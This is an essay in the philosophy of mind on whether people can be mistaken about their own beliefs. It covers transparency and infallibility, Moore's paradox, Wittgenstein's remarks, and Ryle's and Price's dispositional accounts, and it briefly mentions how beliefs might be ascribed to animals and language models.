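# Whether we can be mistaken about our own beliefs, and how beliefs are ascribed to animals and machines

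## What it would mean for belief to be transparent to the believer

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of regarding something as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give as examples the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Most beliefs are this ordinary, and people have few of them in mind at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes self-knowledge as knowledge of one's own mental states. The study of self-knowledge includes how people know what they believe and whether they can be wrong about it. This matters to anyone who wants to find out what somebody else believes, since the obvious way is to ask them.

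Unlike "believe", the verb "know" is factive, which means that its use implies the truth of what follows it. If Anna knows that the bank is open, then it is open, but she can believe that it is open when it is shut. She could therefore think she knows that the bank is open, and discover her mistake when she finds the doors locked. It is much harder to see what could show her that she had never *believed* the bank was open, and had only thought she did.

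Martin Stokhof, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, described the difficulty in a short discussion-board note, *On belief and introspection* (2002). He began from Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that it seems senseless to say that one thinks one believes Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, and then to add "maybe I'm wrong, maybe I don't believe that". Stokhof guessed that this is because belief concerns only a state or disposition of the believer, while knowledge also involves a relation to the world. But Wittgenstein also seems to have held that what people believe must in the end show in what they do. A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions, and people often misjudge their own dispositions. A man can be quite sure that he is patient, or that he would stay calm in a fire, and be wrong. If believing is having a disposition,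 it is unclear why people could not be wrong about their beliefs too.

Stokhof pointed out that the argument needs "I believe" to state a firm conviction, but people often use the phrase to hedge, as in "I believe the train leaves at six". He also asked about religious and ethical beliefs, where "I don't know" seems a perfectly good answer to "Do you believe in an afterlife?" That answer is probably less of a threat to the argument than it appears, because someone who gives it may not have made up her mind, and then she has no belief to be mistaken about. A counterexample would need someone who thinks she holds a belief that she does not hold, or who would sincerely deny one that she does.

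### Three claims under one name

Philosophers use "transparency" for at least three things. One is self-intimation, the claim that anyone who believes something thereby knows, or is in a position to know, that they believe it. A woman who believes her keys are in her coat can say that she believes it without first investigating herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives "transparency thesis" as another name for this doctrine, and Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, uses "transparency" for a closely related claim.

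Infallibility about belief is the claim that whoever thinks they believe something does believe it. It implies that if a man thinks he believes his sister is honest, then he does believe it, whether or not she is honest. Bilgrami calls this "authority". Belief would be introspectively transparent if self-intimation and infallibility both held.

In the transparency method, a person answers the question "do I believe that p?", where p stands for any statement, by considering whether p is true, without looking inward. If a friend asks a woman whether she thinks it will rain, for example, she looks at the sky. Her belief is called transparent because she looks through it at the weather, as if through a pane of glass.

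Bilgrami gives stark versions of the first two claims. Let Bp stand for "she believes that p", so that BBp means "she believes that she believes that p". Self-intimation, in his weaker form, is then Bp → BBp, and infallibility is BBp → Bp. Each is the converse of the other, so neither implies the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person might have only true opinions about her own mind and yet have no opinion about some of what is in it. An extreme case is a small child who believes that the biscuits are in the tin but does not yet have the concept of belief. She has no opinions about her beliefs, and therefore no false ones, so she is infallible about them but does not know that she has them. The opposite case is a man who notices every belief he has but also credits himself with one he lacks, such as a belief in providence, perhaps because his family has always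 held it.

Two further premises can close the gap. The first is that whoever lacks a belief also thinks that she lacks it (¬Bp → B¬Bp), and the second is that nobody holds contradictory opinions about her own beliefs. Suppose someone thinks she believes p but does not. By the first premise, she also thinks that she does not believe p. The second premise rules out this contradiction, so infallibility follows. But the first premise is very strong, since people lack countless beliefs about matters they have never considered and have no opinion about lacking them.

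Bilgrami discusses a case of self-deception in which a woman thinks she believes that her health is fine, while her friends can see from her behaviour that she is full of anxiety about it. In his view, she is not wrong about what she believes. She does believe that her health is fine, but she also has a second belief, of which she is unaware, that she is or may be ill. Bilgrami can therefore keep the claim that we are infallible about our own beliefs, but only by accepting that we can have beliefs we are unaware of.

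The transparency method is independent of both claims. Brie Gertler, a philosopher who doubts that the method explains self-knowledge, points out that it can create the belief it is supposed to reveal. In an example from Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (2011), someone with no view about the weather is asked "Do you believe that it is raining?", looks out of the window, sees rain and says yes. Her answer is true, but she formed the belief only when she looked. The method's success therefore does not show that people know what they already believe. People can also still be wrong about their attitudes when they form opinions about them in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who accepts her therapist's word that she distrusts her mother when in fact she trusts her. Kate fails to recognise an attitude she has and credits herself with one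 she does not have. Because of cases like hers, defenders of infallibility usually restrict it to opinions that people form about themselves in a first-personal way, not on someone else's testimony.

The independence holds in the other direction too. We can imagine a creature whose inner monitor registered each of its beliefs without error. Its beliefs would be introspectively transparent, and it would never need to look at the sky to find out what it believed about the rain.

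### Judging, believing and saying so

A good deal turns on the difference between a judgement and a belief. A judgement is an act or event, the affirming of something in thought, whereas a belief is a lasting state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, but he goes on believing it in between, much as a runner can be someone who runs a six-minute mile while she is fast asleep. (Many philosophers call the passing thought an "occurrent belief" and the lasting state a "dispositional" one.)

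A person is surely in a good position to say what she is judging at this moment, but saying that the judgement belongs to a settled state that will still be there tomorrow is a further step. Christopher Peacocke defends that step on the ground that judging is the basic way of forming a belief, so a conscious judgement gives a person reason to credit herself with the belief. That seems right, but such a reason can mislead. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely reaffirm a statement every time they think about it, although most of their spontaneous behaviour points the other way. He calls such cases in-between because the person has only part of the pattern of dispositions that goes with the belief, so neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is right. He compares them to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life,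 who is neither simply honest nor simply dishonest. If belief can be like that, a person who says "I believe it" may be neither correct nor plainly mistaken.

Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that the statement is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). On the standard approach, someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is shut. A woman who says she is nearly certain but won't pay more than 60 cents may be wrong about how confident she is, even if she is right that she believes the restaurant is open. Her betting is evidence of her confidence, but other attitudes, such as a dislike of gambling, may also affect it.

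In the Blog of the APA's *Looking Without to See Within*, Edward Mark observes that if a friend says she thinks there is beer in the fridge, we might ask why she thinks so, but it would be almost pedantic to ask how she knows that she thinks it. Her statement is an avowal, a sincere first-person statement made without evidence about oneself. A report does rest on such evidence, as in Gertler's example of someone who remembers telling a friend that morning that she feared a third world war, and concludes that she must believe one is coming. Both speakers may say "I believe", but only the second has relied on the kind of evidence an observer would use.

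Listeners normally presume that avowals, such as "I believe that it's raining", are true, and philosophers disagree about why. One explanation is that speakers are better placed than anyone else to know their own minds. Another, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, is that the presumption is a rule of conversation, and a person who replies "no, you don't" has misunderstood how people talk about minds. If the presumption is only a rule of conversation, listeners' deference is no evidence that speakers are accurate. In the 1960s, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong pressed a related worry about infallibility, that where a mistake is logically impossible, it is hard to see what getting it right could amount to. Anyone attracted to infallibility has to decide whether an avowal expresses knowledge or serves some other purpose.

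An avowal must also be sincere. Stokhof stressed that people often say one thing and do another, but that this does not show that they *believe* one thing and do another, because only a sincere utterance supports an inference to belief. He took this to be the gist of Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting "p, but I do not believe that p" even though the sentence could be true. It may be raining when a man does not believe it is, but he cannot sincerely assert both.

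A sincere speaker says what she thinks she believes, but a listener can conclude that she does believe it only if she is infallible about her beliefs. When she sincerely denies believing something, the listener can conclude that she doesn't believe it only if her beliefs are self-intimating, in the strong sense that she would have noticed the belief if she had it. So a philosopher could reasonably trust people's avowals and be suspicious of their denials, as Bilgrami in effect is about the woman who worries about her health.

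Conduct is the other source of evidence, and Stokhof suspected that it is the main one, since people have never put most of their beliefs into words. The two sources can conflict, as with the egalitarian who does not act on his convictions. Stokhof thought that if such a man consistently acted against them, observers would doubt his sincerity before they doubted that he knew what he believed.

### What the main theories of belief imply

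How surprising it would be to be wrong about one's own beliefs depends on what beliefs are. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions, which in most recent versions includes dispositions to private feelings and thoughts as well as outward behaviour. Representationalists hold that it is to have an internal state with that content that plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for reasoning and planning. Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson made prominent, is the view that an agent believes whatever the best rational interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it.

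Stokhof stated his puzzle for the first of these theories, but it also arises for the other two. A person cannot tell by looking inward what role one of her internal states will play in her future reasoning. She also has no obvious privilege in interpreting her own behaviour, although she sees more of it than anyone else. On all three theories, believing involves more than what is present to her mind when she is asked, so the senselessness of the Amsterdam sentence needs explaining.

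One explanation appeals to rationality. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012) that the relation between believing something and believing that one believes it is constitutive, meaning that having the one is part of what it is to have the other. He relied partly on the incoherence of affirming something while denying that one believes it. He confined the claim to "available" beliefs, those that a person is poised to assent to, reason from and act on. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes the difficult cases, in which a belief guides what someone does even though she would not assent to it.

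Bilgrami proposes instead that "belief" can mean either a disposition or a commitment, which obliges the believer to accept whatever follows from it. A person can repeatedly fall short of a commitment and still have it, provided she is ready to try to do better, whereas repeated failure to act on a disposition in suitable conditions casts doubt on whether it exists. He claims infallibility only for commitments. This would resolve Stokhof's puzzle, because the man who sincerely says that Amsterdam is the capital has committed himself to that claim, and he might misjudge only his disposition. But commitments are a poorer guide to conduct than dispositions. If we hear that a colleague is committed to a bridge's being safe, we have only part of what we need to predict whether he will act as though it is.

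Among adult humans these disagreements seldom cause practical trouble, because what people say mostly agrees with what they do, and each can be used to check the other. Animals can't say what they believe, so if a dog has beliefs, people must ascribe them from its behaviour. Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. His opponents reply that infants and other mammals resemble adult humans in their biology and behaviour, and that it is hard to describe their mental lives usefully without mentioning beliefs. If a dog has beliefs but lacks the concept of belief, then, like the child with the biscuit tin, it cannot be wrong about its beliefs, simply because it has no view of them.

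Language models present almost the reverse difficulty. A language model is a program that learns from vast quantities of text to produce more of it. It readily produces sentences beginning "I believe" on any subject, but whether those sentences express beliefs is disputed. Asking whether the model is sincere can't settle the dispute, because a speaker can be sincere only if it has beliefs for its words to match. Checking its words against its conduct is also harder than with a person, because so much of what a model does is produce words. Researchers do have a tool that they lack in ordinary conversation with a person. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a piece of information in the model's internal activations, and so look for the belief where a representationalist would expect to find it.

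## Moore and Wittgenstein on the mistake one cannot make, 1942 to 1951

Wittgenstein's remarks on belief and error date mostly from the 1940s, and many of them reply to G. E. Moore, whose chair in philosophy at Cambridge he took over in 1939. In 1942 Moore published an example of his paradox, observing that it would be absurd for a man to say that he went to the pictures last Tuesday and then add "but I don't believe that I did". In 1944 he gave a second example, "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not". Both statements could be true, since a man can go to the cinema and forget about it, and people are often wrong about who is at home. The man's wife can say without absurdity that he went and doesn't believe it, and he can say later that he went but didn't believe it at the time. The absurdity arises only when he speaks about his own present belief.

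Moore had been thinking about such sentences since his *Ethics* of 1912, according to *Some Paradoxes of Counterprivacy*, and his solution hardly changed. He distinguished what a speaker asserts from what he implies by asserting it. A man who says that he went to the pictures on Tuesday asserts nothing about his own mind, but he implies that he believes he went. If he adds that he doesn't believe it, he denies what he has just implied. He does not contradict himself, because his two assertions can both be true. The second example needs only the weaker claim that whoever asserts something implies that he does not believe the opposite. Williams (1996) attributes this claim to Moore in *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion*.

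This seems right, but "implies" is vague. It can't mean that the belief follows logically from the assertion, because people lie. If it means only that people usually believe what they say, Moore's sentence should seem merely surprising, like a punctual man arriving late, but it seems absurd. According to PhilPapers' summary, most later explanations of the spoken paradox replace Moore's implication with a rule that speakers must believe, or even know, what they assert. But a man who silently thinks "it's raining, and I don't believe it is" has implied nothing to anyone and broken no rule of assertion, yet his thought is just as absurd.

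Moore read a paper on the subject to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge in October 1944, and Wittgenstein wrote to him straight afterwards, urging him to publish it. Wittgenstein thought the absurdity was like a contradiction, though it wasn't one, and he disliked Moore's psychological explanation of it. McGinn (2011), in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*, quotes an example from Wittgenstein's letter. A man asks whether a fire is burning next door, and his friend replies that he believes so. The man can't complain that he wanted to hear about the fire and not about his friend's state of mind, because the friend has answered the question, if a little cautiously.

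### "I believe" and "suppose I believe"

Wittgenstein returned to the paradox in remarks he wrote mostly between October 1948 and the spring of 1949. They appear in his *Philosophical Investigations* (fourth edition, 2009), whose editors warn that this part of the book was still work in progress. He restates the paradox by observing that people use "I believe that this is the case" much as they use "this is the case", but do not use the supposition that they believe something is the case like the supposition that it is the case.

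If one of two friends planning a picnic says "It's going to rain" or "I believe it's going to rain", the other starts to think about eating indoors. The two sentences differ when the friends merely suppose them to be true. If they suppose that it is going to rain, they can conclude that the sandwiches will get wet. If they suppose that one of them *believes* it is going to rain, they can conclude that she will bring an umbrella, but not that the sandwiches will get wet. The sentences also differ in the past tense, where "I believed then that it was going to rain" describes the speaker and "It rained then" describes the weather.

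So the same verb seems to concern the weather in one place and a person in another. Two expressions can look alike without having the same sort of use, which Wittgenstein illustrates with arithmetic. He compares insisting that "I believed" must mean in the past tense exactly what "I believe" means in the present to insisting that √−1 must mean for −1 just what √1 means for 1.

McGinn argues that this is the puzzle that really interested Wittgenstein, and that most interpreters have missed it. They stop at the first half, saying that if "I believe p" amounts to asserting p, then Moore's sentence amounts to a contradiction, which is why it sounds like one. McGinn replies that this does not explain how what we assert with "I believe p" can differ from what we suppose with "suppose I believe p".

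### "I thought I knew"

The comparison with knowledge comes from the last two years of Wittgenstein's life. In 1949 he stayed with his former pupil Norman Malcolm in Ithaca, New York, where they discussed Moore's claim to know for certain such things as "here is one hand". He later wrote the remarks that open *On Certainty* (1969) on foolscap that he seems to have bought in Vienna early in 1950. His editors chose the title and selected the remarks. P. M. S. Hacker, in his new edition of *On Certainty* (2025), complains that the original editors cut passages about certainty and doubt concerning other people's minds. The 1969 text therefore separates two subjects that Wittgenstein was writing about side by side.

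Early in these notes Wittgenstein says that "I know" seems to describe a state of affairs which guarantees what is known, and that "one always forgets the expression 'I thought I knew'". If a man knows that there is a hand in front of him, then there is one, but his *saying* that he knows doesn't show that there is, even if he isn't lying. Someone still has to show that he knows, because his assurance amounts to "I can't be making a mistake", and giving that assurance doesn't establish that he can't be.

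A few remarks later, Wittgenstein writes that Moore's view comes down to treating knowing like believing, surmising, doubting and being convinced, in that the statement "I know ..." can't be a mistake. If that were right, we could infer from someone's sincere "I know that p" that p is true. Moore never put his view like this, and he would surely have denied that his sincerity proved he had two hands. But he did list things he knew as though his saying so carried some weight, and Wittgenstein objects to that. Wittgenstein also assumes here, without argument, that "I believe", "I surmise" and "I am convinced" can't be mistakes.

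He explains why a person's assurance is sometimes worth having. If a trustworthy man tells me that someone still has both hands, I believe him because I accept that he could have checked, for example by looking under the bandages. It is much less clear how he would check that he believes she has both hands, yet we take people's word about their beliefs even more readily.

We can say "He believes it, but it isn't so", but not "He knows it ...". Wittgenstein denies that this comes from a difference between two mental states, because a man's conviction may be exactly the same whether he knows something or falsely believes it. To suppose that "believe" and "know" must stand for two states, he says, would be like supposing that "I" and "Ludwig" must stand for two people. If he is right, nobody can tell whether she knows something by noticing how convinced she is.

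These remarks suggest an argument about Anna and her bank.

1. Anna says, sincerely and with complete conviction, "I know that the bank is open."
2. Because "know" is factive, her statement can be true only if the bank is open.
3. The bank is shut.
4. So her statement is false, however sincere she is. She thought she knew, and she didn't.
5. If she had said "I believe that the bank is open", the locked doors would not have made her statement false, because "believe" is not factive. They would have shown only that her belief was false.

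Her belief survives the discovery so well that it helps to explain why she walked to the bank in the first place. (Logicians have since proved a formal version of the asymmetry.)

The argument is sound, but it removes only one source of error, so it does not establish that people can't be wrong about what they believe. If the bank is closed, Anna is wrong to think she knows it is open, but she can still be right to think she believes it is. Even if the bank is open, she might fail to know it because she only guessed. Most philosophers also think that knowing something requires believing it, so she might fail to know that the bank is open because she doesn't really believe it. The five steps don't rule that out.

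People can also be wrong about many states that are not factive. Wanting, like believing, is not factive, since people want things that never happen. Crispin Wright, in *Self-Knowledge: The Wittgensteinian Legacy* (2000), discusses the scene in Jane Austen's *Emma* in which Emma Woodhouse hears that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley. Emma is disconcerted by how much she minds, thinks it over for a few minutes, and realises that he must marry nobody but herself. If someone had asked her that morning whether she wanted this, she would presumably have sincerely denied it. She would have been wrong about what she wanted, so the fact that a state is not factive is not enough to rule out error about it.

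So the argument also needs the premise that a person can be wrong about her own state only by being wrong about something outside her. Stokhof's guess that belief concerns only the believer, while knowledge also involves the world, makes this premise look natural. But people misjudge their own patience, which also concerns only themselves. For the argument to work, Wittgenstein would need to show that believing is unlike patience.

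### Mistrusting one's own belief

Wittgenstein's best attempt is in his remarks on Moore's paradox. He considers the idea that "I believe it's raining" describes the speaker's state of mind and so indirectly describes the weather, as one might describe a photograph in order to describe its subject. But anyone who relies on a photograph can ask whether it is a good one. If the comparison held, a person should likewise be able to say "I believe it's raining, and my belief is reliable, so I rely on it", yet nobody talks like that. He concludes that "one can mistrust one's own senses, but not one's own belief."

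A driver who sees what looks like a pool of water on a hot road doesn't trust her eyes, because she knows about mirages. She can't distrust her belief that there is water ahead in the same way, because in distrusting it she has at least begun to give it up. A belief is the conclusion she draws after weighing the evidence from her eyes. She can't call a particular belief false while she still holds it, though she can admit that some of her beliefs are probably false.

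Wittgenstein makes the same point with an imaginary verb, here called "misbelieve", that means "to believe falsely". "He misbelieves that it's raining" would be useful, and so would "I misbelieved it yesterday". But "I misbelieve that it's raining" would have no use, because the speaker would be telling us both that it is raining and that it isn't. McGinn points out that seeing is different. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and a person can say that she sees them as unequal and add that they are equal.

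According to these remarks, the driver can't regard a belief she holds as *false*. Someone might accept this and still think she can be wrong about whether she *holds* the belief, which infallibility rules out.

The way people use "I believe" connects them. If "I believe that Amsterdam is the capital" is ordinarily a way of saying that Amsterdam is the capital, then a speaker who adds "but maybe I'm wrong" is doubting whether Amsterdam is the capital. If she explains that she meant she might be wrong about believing it, her listeners will be confused, because she has already given her opinion. This probably best explains why Stokhof's example sounds senseless.

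The word "cannot" therefore works here as it does in "a bishop cannot move to a square of the other colour", which states a rule of chess rather than a finding from watching bishops. It does not report a limit on ability, as it does in "a man cannot lift a lorry". Wittgenstein is describing how people talk about belief, not claiming that they perceive their own beliefs infallibly.

Wittgenstein had reasons for rejecting altogether the idea that we know our own beliefs by inner eyesight. Wright compares this view to a man looking into a kaleidoscope, whose word we take for the patterns because only he can see them. If people found out about their beliefs like that, it ought to make sense to say "I seem to believe it", as one might say "I seem to see a red triangle". Other people can say that I seem to believe something, but I don't say it of myself. In the same remarks Wittgenstein considers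 whether believing is a kind of disposition, and asks how he would recognise his own. It seems he would have to listen to himself talking and draw conclusions, as other people do, and he thinks this gets his relation to his own words quite wrong.

Wright adds an argument using an example from Davidson. Anyone can see that an arm is red, but recognising it as sunburnt requires knowing what caused the redness, and no one can tell that from the redness alone. In the same way, whether a state of mind is an expectation or a belief about some particular thing depends on how it connects with what the person says and does, then and later. She can't see those connections by looking inward. The argument works well against the kaleidoscope, but it also makes the believer's authority harder to understand, because she can't see her future conduct in any other way either.

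### Expressing a belief and reporting one

Interpreters disagree about what Wittgenstein wanted to put in place of the idea that we know our beliefs by looking inward. On the expressive reading, a person who says she believes something is expressing the belief, not reporting that she has it. This reading extends Wittgenstein's suggestion that a child learns to say "I'm in pain" as a replacement for crying, which can be faked but can't be mistaken. If "I believe it will rain" similarly expresses an opinion about the weather, the speaker isn't making a report about herself that could be wrong.

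This fits much of what Wittgenstein says. He warns against taking a hesitant assertion for an assertion of hesitancy. On his view, a man who says "I believe the train leaves at six" is being tentative about the train, not describing his own tentativeness. Wittgenstein also notes that if "I believe it is so" throws light on the speaker, then so does "It is so". A teacher who asks a pupil for the capital of France wants to learn about the pupil, and can do so from the single word "Paris". Everything a person sincerely asserts is evidence of her beliefs, whether or not she mentions them, and she can supply that evidence without having any opinion about her own mind.

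McGinn builds her solution to the restated paradox on a similar idea. In her account, people first learn to say "I believe" as they learn to make judgements about the world and to speak for themselves. They learn only later to suppose that they, or others, believe something. In doing so, they turn from judging to thinking about a person who judges, not from the outer world to an inner one. So "suppose I believe" depends on the ordinary use of "I believe", and we were wrong to expect the reverse.

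The account removes much of the mystery, but it depends heavily on the order in which people learn the two uses. To support that order, McGinn cites a parallel remark of Wittgenstein's about wishes and gives no evidence from children. The order may not matter much anyway. A small child may learn "hot!" as a warning before she can use it to describe anything, but "the stove is hot" still describes the stove. Similarly, "I believe" could begin as a way of giving an opinion and later also state a fact about the speaker.

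There are strong signs that it does state one. Wright lists four difficulties for the expressive reading of "I am in pain", and they carry over to belief:

- The sentence has a past tense, "I believed that the bridge was safe", which plainly reports something.
- Other people can know that I believe the bridge is safe, so there must be something there for them to know.
- It follows from "I believe that the bridge is safe" that somebody believes it, and nothing follows from a mere cry.
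- The words also make sense after "if", as in "if I believe that the bridge is safe, I shouldn't mind crossing it".

Wright thinks that an expressivist can answer these objections. Someone who says "I promise to be on time" is making a promise, not describing one. Yet the same words express something that could be true or false in "If I promise to be on time, I'll have to leave now". Likewise, an expressivist can accept that "I believe p" has a content that is true or false of the speaker, and claim only that people don't normally use the sentence to assert that content.

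Wright thinks silent thought defeats the expressivist reading. Someone can think "my headache has gone" without any outward sign, and her thought has as much authority as the spoken words would have. An explanation based on what people do with words in public can't account for that. The objection is weaker for belief than for headaches. When a juror silently thinks "I believe he did it", an expressivist can reply that her thought simply is the judgement that he did it, whereas a thought about a headache involves no comparable judgement about the outside world. But this reply explains only the juror's judgement at that moment, not why she is right that she has a lasting belief.

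### Authority as part of having beliefs

On the constitutive reading, being an authority on one's own beliefs is part of being a believer, so this authority needs no mechanism to explain it. In formulating this view, Wright separates avowals of sensations, such as "my feet are sore", from avowals of attitudes, such as "I believe that term ends on the 27th". An avowal of a sensation must be true if the speaker understands it and is sincere. Avowals of attitudes have a weaker authority, because self-deception and wishful thinking can lead a sincere person who understands her own words to say something false about her attitudes.

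But Wright also thinks that nobody can lose this weaker authority altogether. If a man turns out to be colour-blind, his friends stop asking him about colours, and if his memory proves hopeless, they stop relying on it. They can't, however, decide that he is sincere and understands what he is saying, yet is constantly wrong about what he believes, hopes and intends, because they would then no longer be treating him as someone who has beliefs and intentions at all. This seems plausible, and it is much weaker than infallibility, since he could still be wrong about any particular belief, hope or intention.

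Wright calls the general position the Default View. It holds that we must accept what a person is willing to avow about her attitudes, and ascribe to her only the attitudes she is willing to avow, unless we can make better sense of her by doing otherwise. The first requirement amounts to infallibility and the second to self-intimation, both subject to that exception. Annalisa Coliva, who has written on both Wittgenstein and self-knowledge, instead distinguishes beliefs that are commitments from dispositions. She defends a constitutive account of the commitments, much as Bilgrami does, but allows that people discover their dispositions from evidence and can get them wrong.

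Wright himself is uneasy about the Default View. Wittgenstein's answer to why believers should have this standing is that this is simply how people talk about minds, and that the trouble comes from demanding a deeper explanation. Wright finds that dogmatic. We can explain why we take the word of the man with the kaleidoscope, so we need some reason to think that belief calls for no explanation. Any such reason would be part of the philosophical explanation that Wittgenstein wanted to do without. The complaint seems fair, because even an accurate description of our practice of trusting people about their beliefs doesn't show that they deserve that trust.

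### "I thought I believed it, but I never did"

People sometimes say they were wrong about what they believed. Suppose an insurance salesman tells his customers for years that his company's policy is the best on the market, and would swear that he means it. Then his brother asks him for advice, and the salesman recommends a rival's policy without hesitating. Afterwards he says, "I thought I believed it, but I never did."

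A defender of infallibility can explain away many remarks of this kind. Some are about believing *in* something, which also involves trust or devotion. A woman who says that she never really believed in the party may have accepted its whole programme but lacked loyalty. Others are errors of memory, since a man who has lost his faith may find it hard to imagine that he ever had it. And the salesman may have got used to saying that the policy was the best without ever considering whether it was. These explanations are often right, but there is no obvious reason why one of them must be right every time.

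The salesman is speaking in the past tense, but his example still counts against Wittgenstein's point about the present. If what he says today is true, then last year he thought he believed that the policy was the best, but didn't believe it. He couldn't sensibly have said so at the time, but that doesn't show that it was false. Moore's examples are important because they can be true of a man even though he can't sensibly say them.

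The present-tense version of the salesman's remark is a case of Moore's paradox. Moore's second example has the form "I believe that q, but it is not so". Replacing q with "I believe that the policy is the best" gives "I believe that I believe the policy is the best, but I don't". That is absurd, but so is "I think I know the answer, but I don't", and nobody infers from the absurdity of the second remark that people always know what they think they know.

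Claims to know and claims to believe differ only in their more cautious versions. "I think I know the answer, but I may be wrong" is an everyday remark, but "I think I believe it, but I may be wrong about that" makes a listener wonder what has happened. The argument from factivity helps to explain the difference. Someone who thinks she knows something always has an obvious reason for caution, because it may not be true, but she needs an unusual reason to doubt that she believes it. The salesman has such a reason, so the second remark would make sense coming from him.

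Wittgenstein more or less concedes this. He says that we could imagine circumstances in which it made sense to say "Judging from my words, this is what I believe", and that someone might then also say "It is raining and I don't believe it". We would have to picture behaviour that suggested two beings were speaking through one mouth. McGinn takes him to mean cases in which a person tries to see herself as others see her, and insists that this use depends on the normal one. She may well be right, but a sentence used in an unusual way can still be true. Coliva argues that a self-deceived person who has found out what she is disposed to think can reasonably judge that she believes something and that it is false.

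It may not take two beings to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." John Turri, an American philosopher, imagined a woman called Ellie who says this calmly because a theory has convinced her that there are no such things as beliefs. If her theory is false and she is reaching for her umbrella, her listeners will conclude that she does believe it is raining and is wrong about her own mind.

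The Default View can accommodate both Ellie and the salesman, because in each case we make better sense of what the person does by overruling what they say. The view gives no rule for how much conduct it takes to outweigh a sincere statement. The salesman's advice to his brother might show that he never believed in the policy, or that he believed in it until his brother asked.

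## Belief as a disposition, and the first objections, 1949 to 1981

Whether the insurance salesman ever believed in his policy depends on what believing in it involves besides saying so. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an influential answer in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he attacked the idea that each mind is private and can be observed only by the person who has it.

Ryle describes a man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. He readily tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell on possible disasters and to warn other skaters. In Ryle's view, to believe that the ice is thin is to have these tendencies, which are not signs of a separate, underlying belief.

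Some tendencies show themselves in only one way, as a cigarette smoker's habit does in smoking cigarettes. Greed can show itself in many ways, such as taking the last slice of cake, underpaying staff or marrying for money. Philosophers now call such a disposition "multi-track". Ryle thinks that "believe" works more like "greedy", and he blames a good deal of bad philosophy on overlooking this. Nobody sees a solicitor "solicitoring", only drafting a will or defending a client, and it would be silly to infer that he does his solicitoring in secret. Ryle thinks philosophers made much the same mistake when they failed to observe anyone performing an act of believing and concluded that people must perform it inside their heads.

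For Ryle, "know" stands for a capacity to get things right, whereas "believe" stands for a tendency and belongs with words for motives. That is why we ask *how* someone knows that the ice is thin but *why* he believes it. Beliefs can be obstinate, whole-hearted or contagious, and like aversions they can be "unacknowledged". So Ryle rejects self-intimation. On his account, a man can have most of the skater's tendencies without noticing them.

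No one shows all of these tendencies all the time. Ryle points out that we still say that a man knows French even if he fails to answer in French when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. Likewise, the skater may give no warning because he hasn't seen the other skaters or, in a version Schwitzgebel mentions, because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Philosophers allow for such cases by saying that a believer will do these things "other things being equal". The phrase is useful only if we reject some excuses. If a man skates cheerfully across the middle every day and his friends blame absent-mindedness each time, they tell us nothing by saying that he believes the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation useless.

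H. H. Price, a colleague of Ryle's at Oxford, developed the analysis in his Gifford Lectures of 1960. In *The Dispositional Analysis* he begins with a simpler theory, proposed by R. B. Braithwaite in the 1930s, that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Price believes that Vladivostok is a large town, but he would behave the same way if it were a tiny village, because its size has never mattered to anything he does. Even when a belief does matter, a person may not act as if it were true. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one for breakfast because he mistakes it for a mushroom.

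Price therefore borrows an idea from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. When a person comes to believe something, she adds it to her stock of premises and is then disposed to use it, together with her other premises, to work out what to do. The man at breakfast still has "toadstools are poisonous" in his stock, but he lacks the premise that there is a toadstool on his plate.

In *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, Price adds many more ways a belief can show itself. Doing nothing can show a belief, as when a passenger leaves the map unopened because he thinks the car is on the right road. Hope and fear can too, since nobody hopes for what she thinks impossible or is already sure of. Price regards surprise as about the best evidence of all. If he believes that a colleague has gone away for the weekend, he will be a little surprised to see a light in the colleague's rooms on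 Saturday evening, and the more confident he was, the more surprised he will be. In *The Dispositional Analysis: Inference and Assent*, he adds that someone who believes something tends to believe its consequences as well. If a man says that a quadrangle is square, and is not at all surprised to find one side three yards longer than the next, we start to doubt that he believes it, although Price thinks it more likely that he was tired or flustered and missed the connection.

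### Finding out about oneself as others do

Stokhof's puzzle depends on the fact that people misjudge their own dispositions. Ryle accepts the implication that people find out about themselves in principle just as they find out about others. A teacher learns that a pupil is lazy, ambitious and witty by following his work, noticing his excuses and comparing him with other pupils. A pupil judging himself has more evidence in some ways, because he hears his own silent remarks and is always present when he makes his excuses, but he will find it hard to be neutral. Ryle concludes that the differences are only of degree, and that some of them favour the observer.

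He supports this by pointing out that people deceive themselves about their motives, and deny in good faith that they are irritated when they plainly are. He argues that such mistakes would be impossible if people were automatically aware of their own states of mind. This is a good argument against the view that motives and moods are self-intimating. But none of his examples is a mistake about an ordinary belief like the skater's, and the things he says we learn about ourselves by observation are mostly traits, such as conceit or a talent for long division. It is much less plausible that the skater has to notice himself shuddering before he can say that he thinks the ice is thin.

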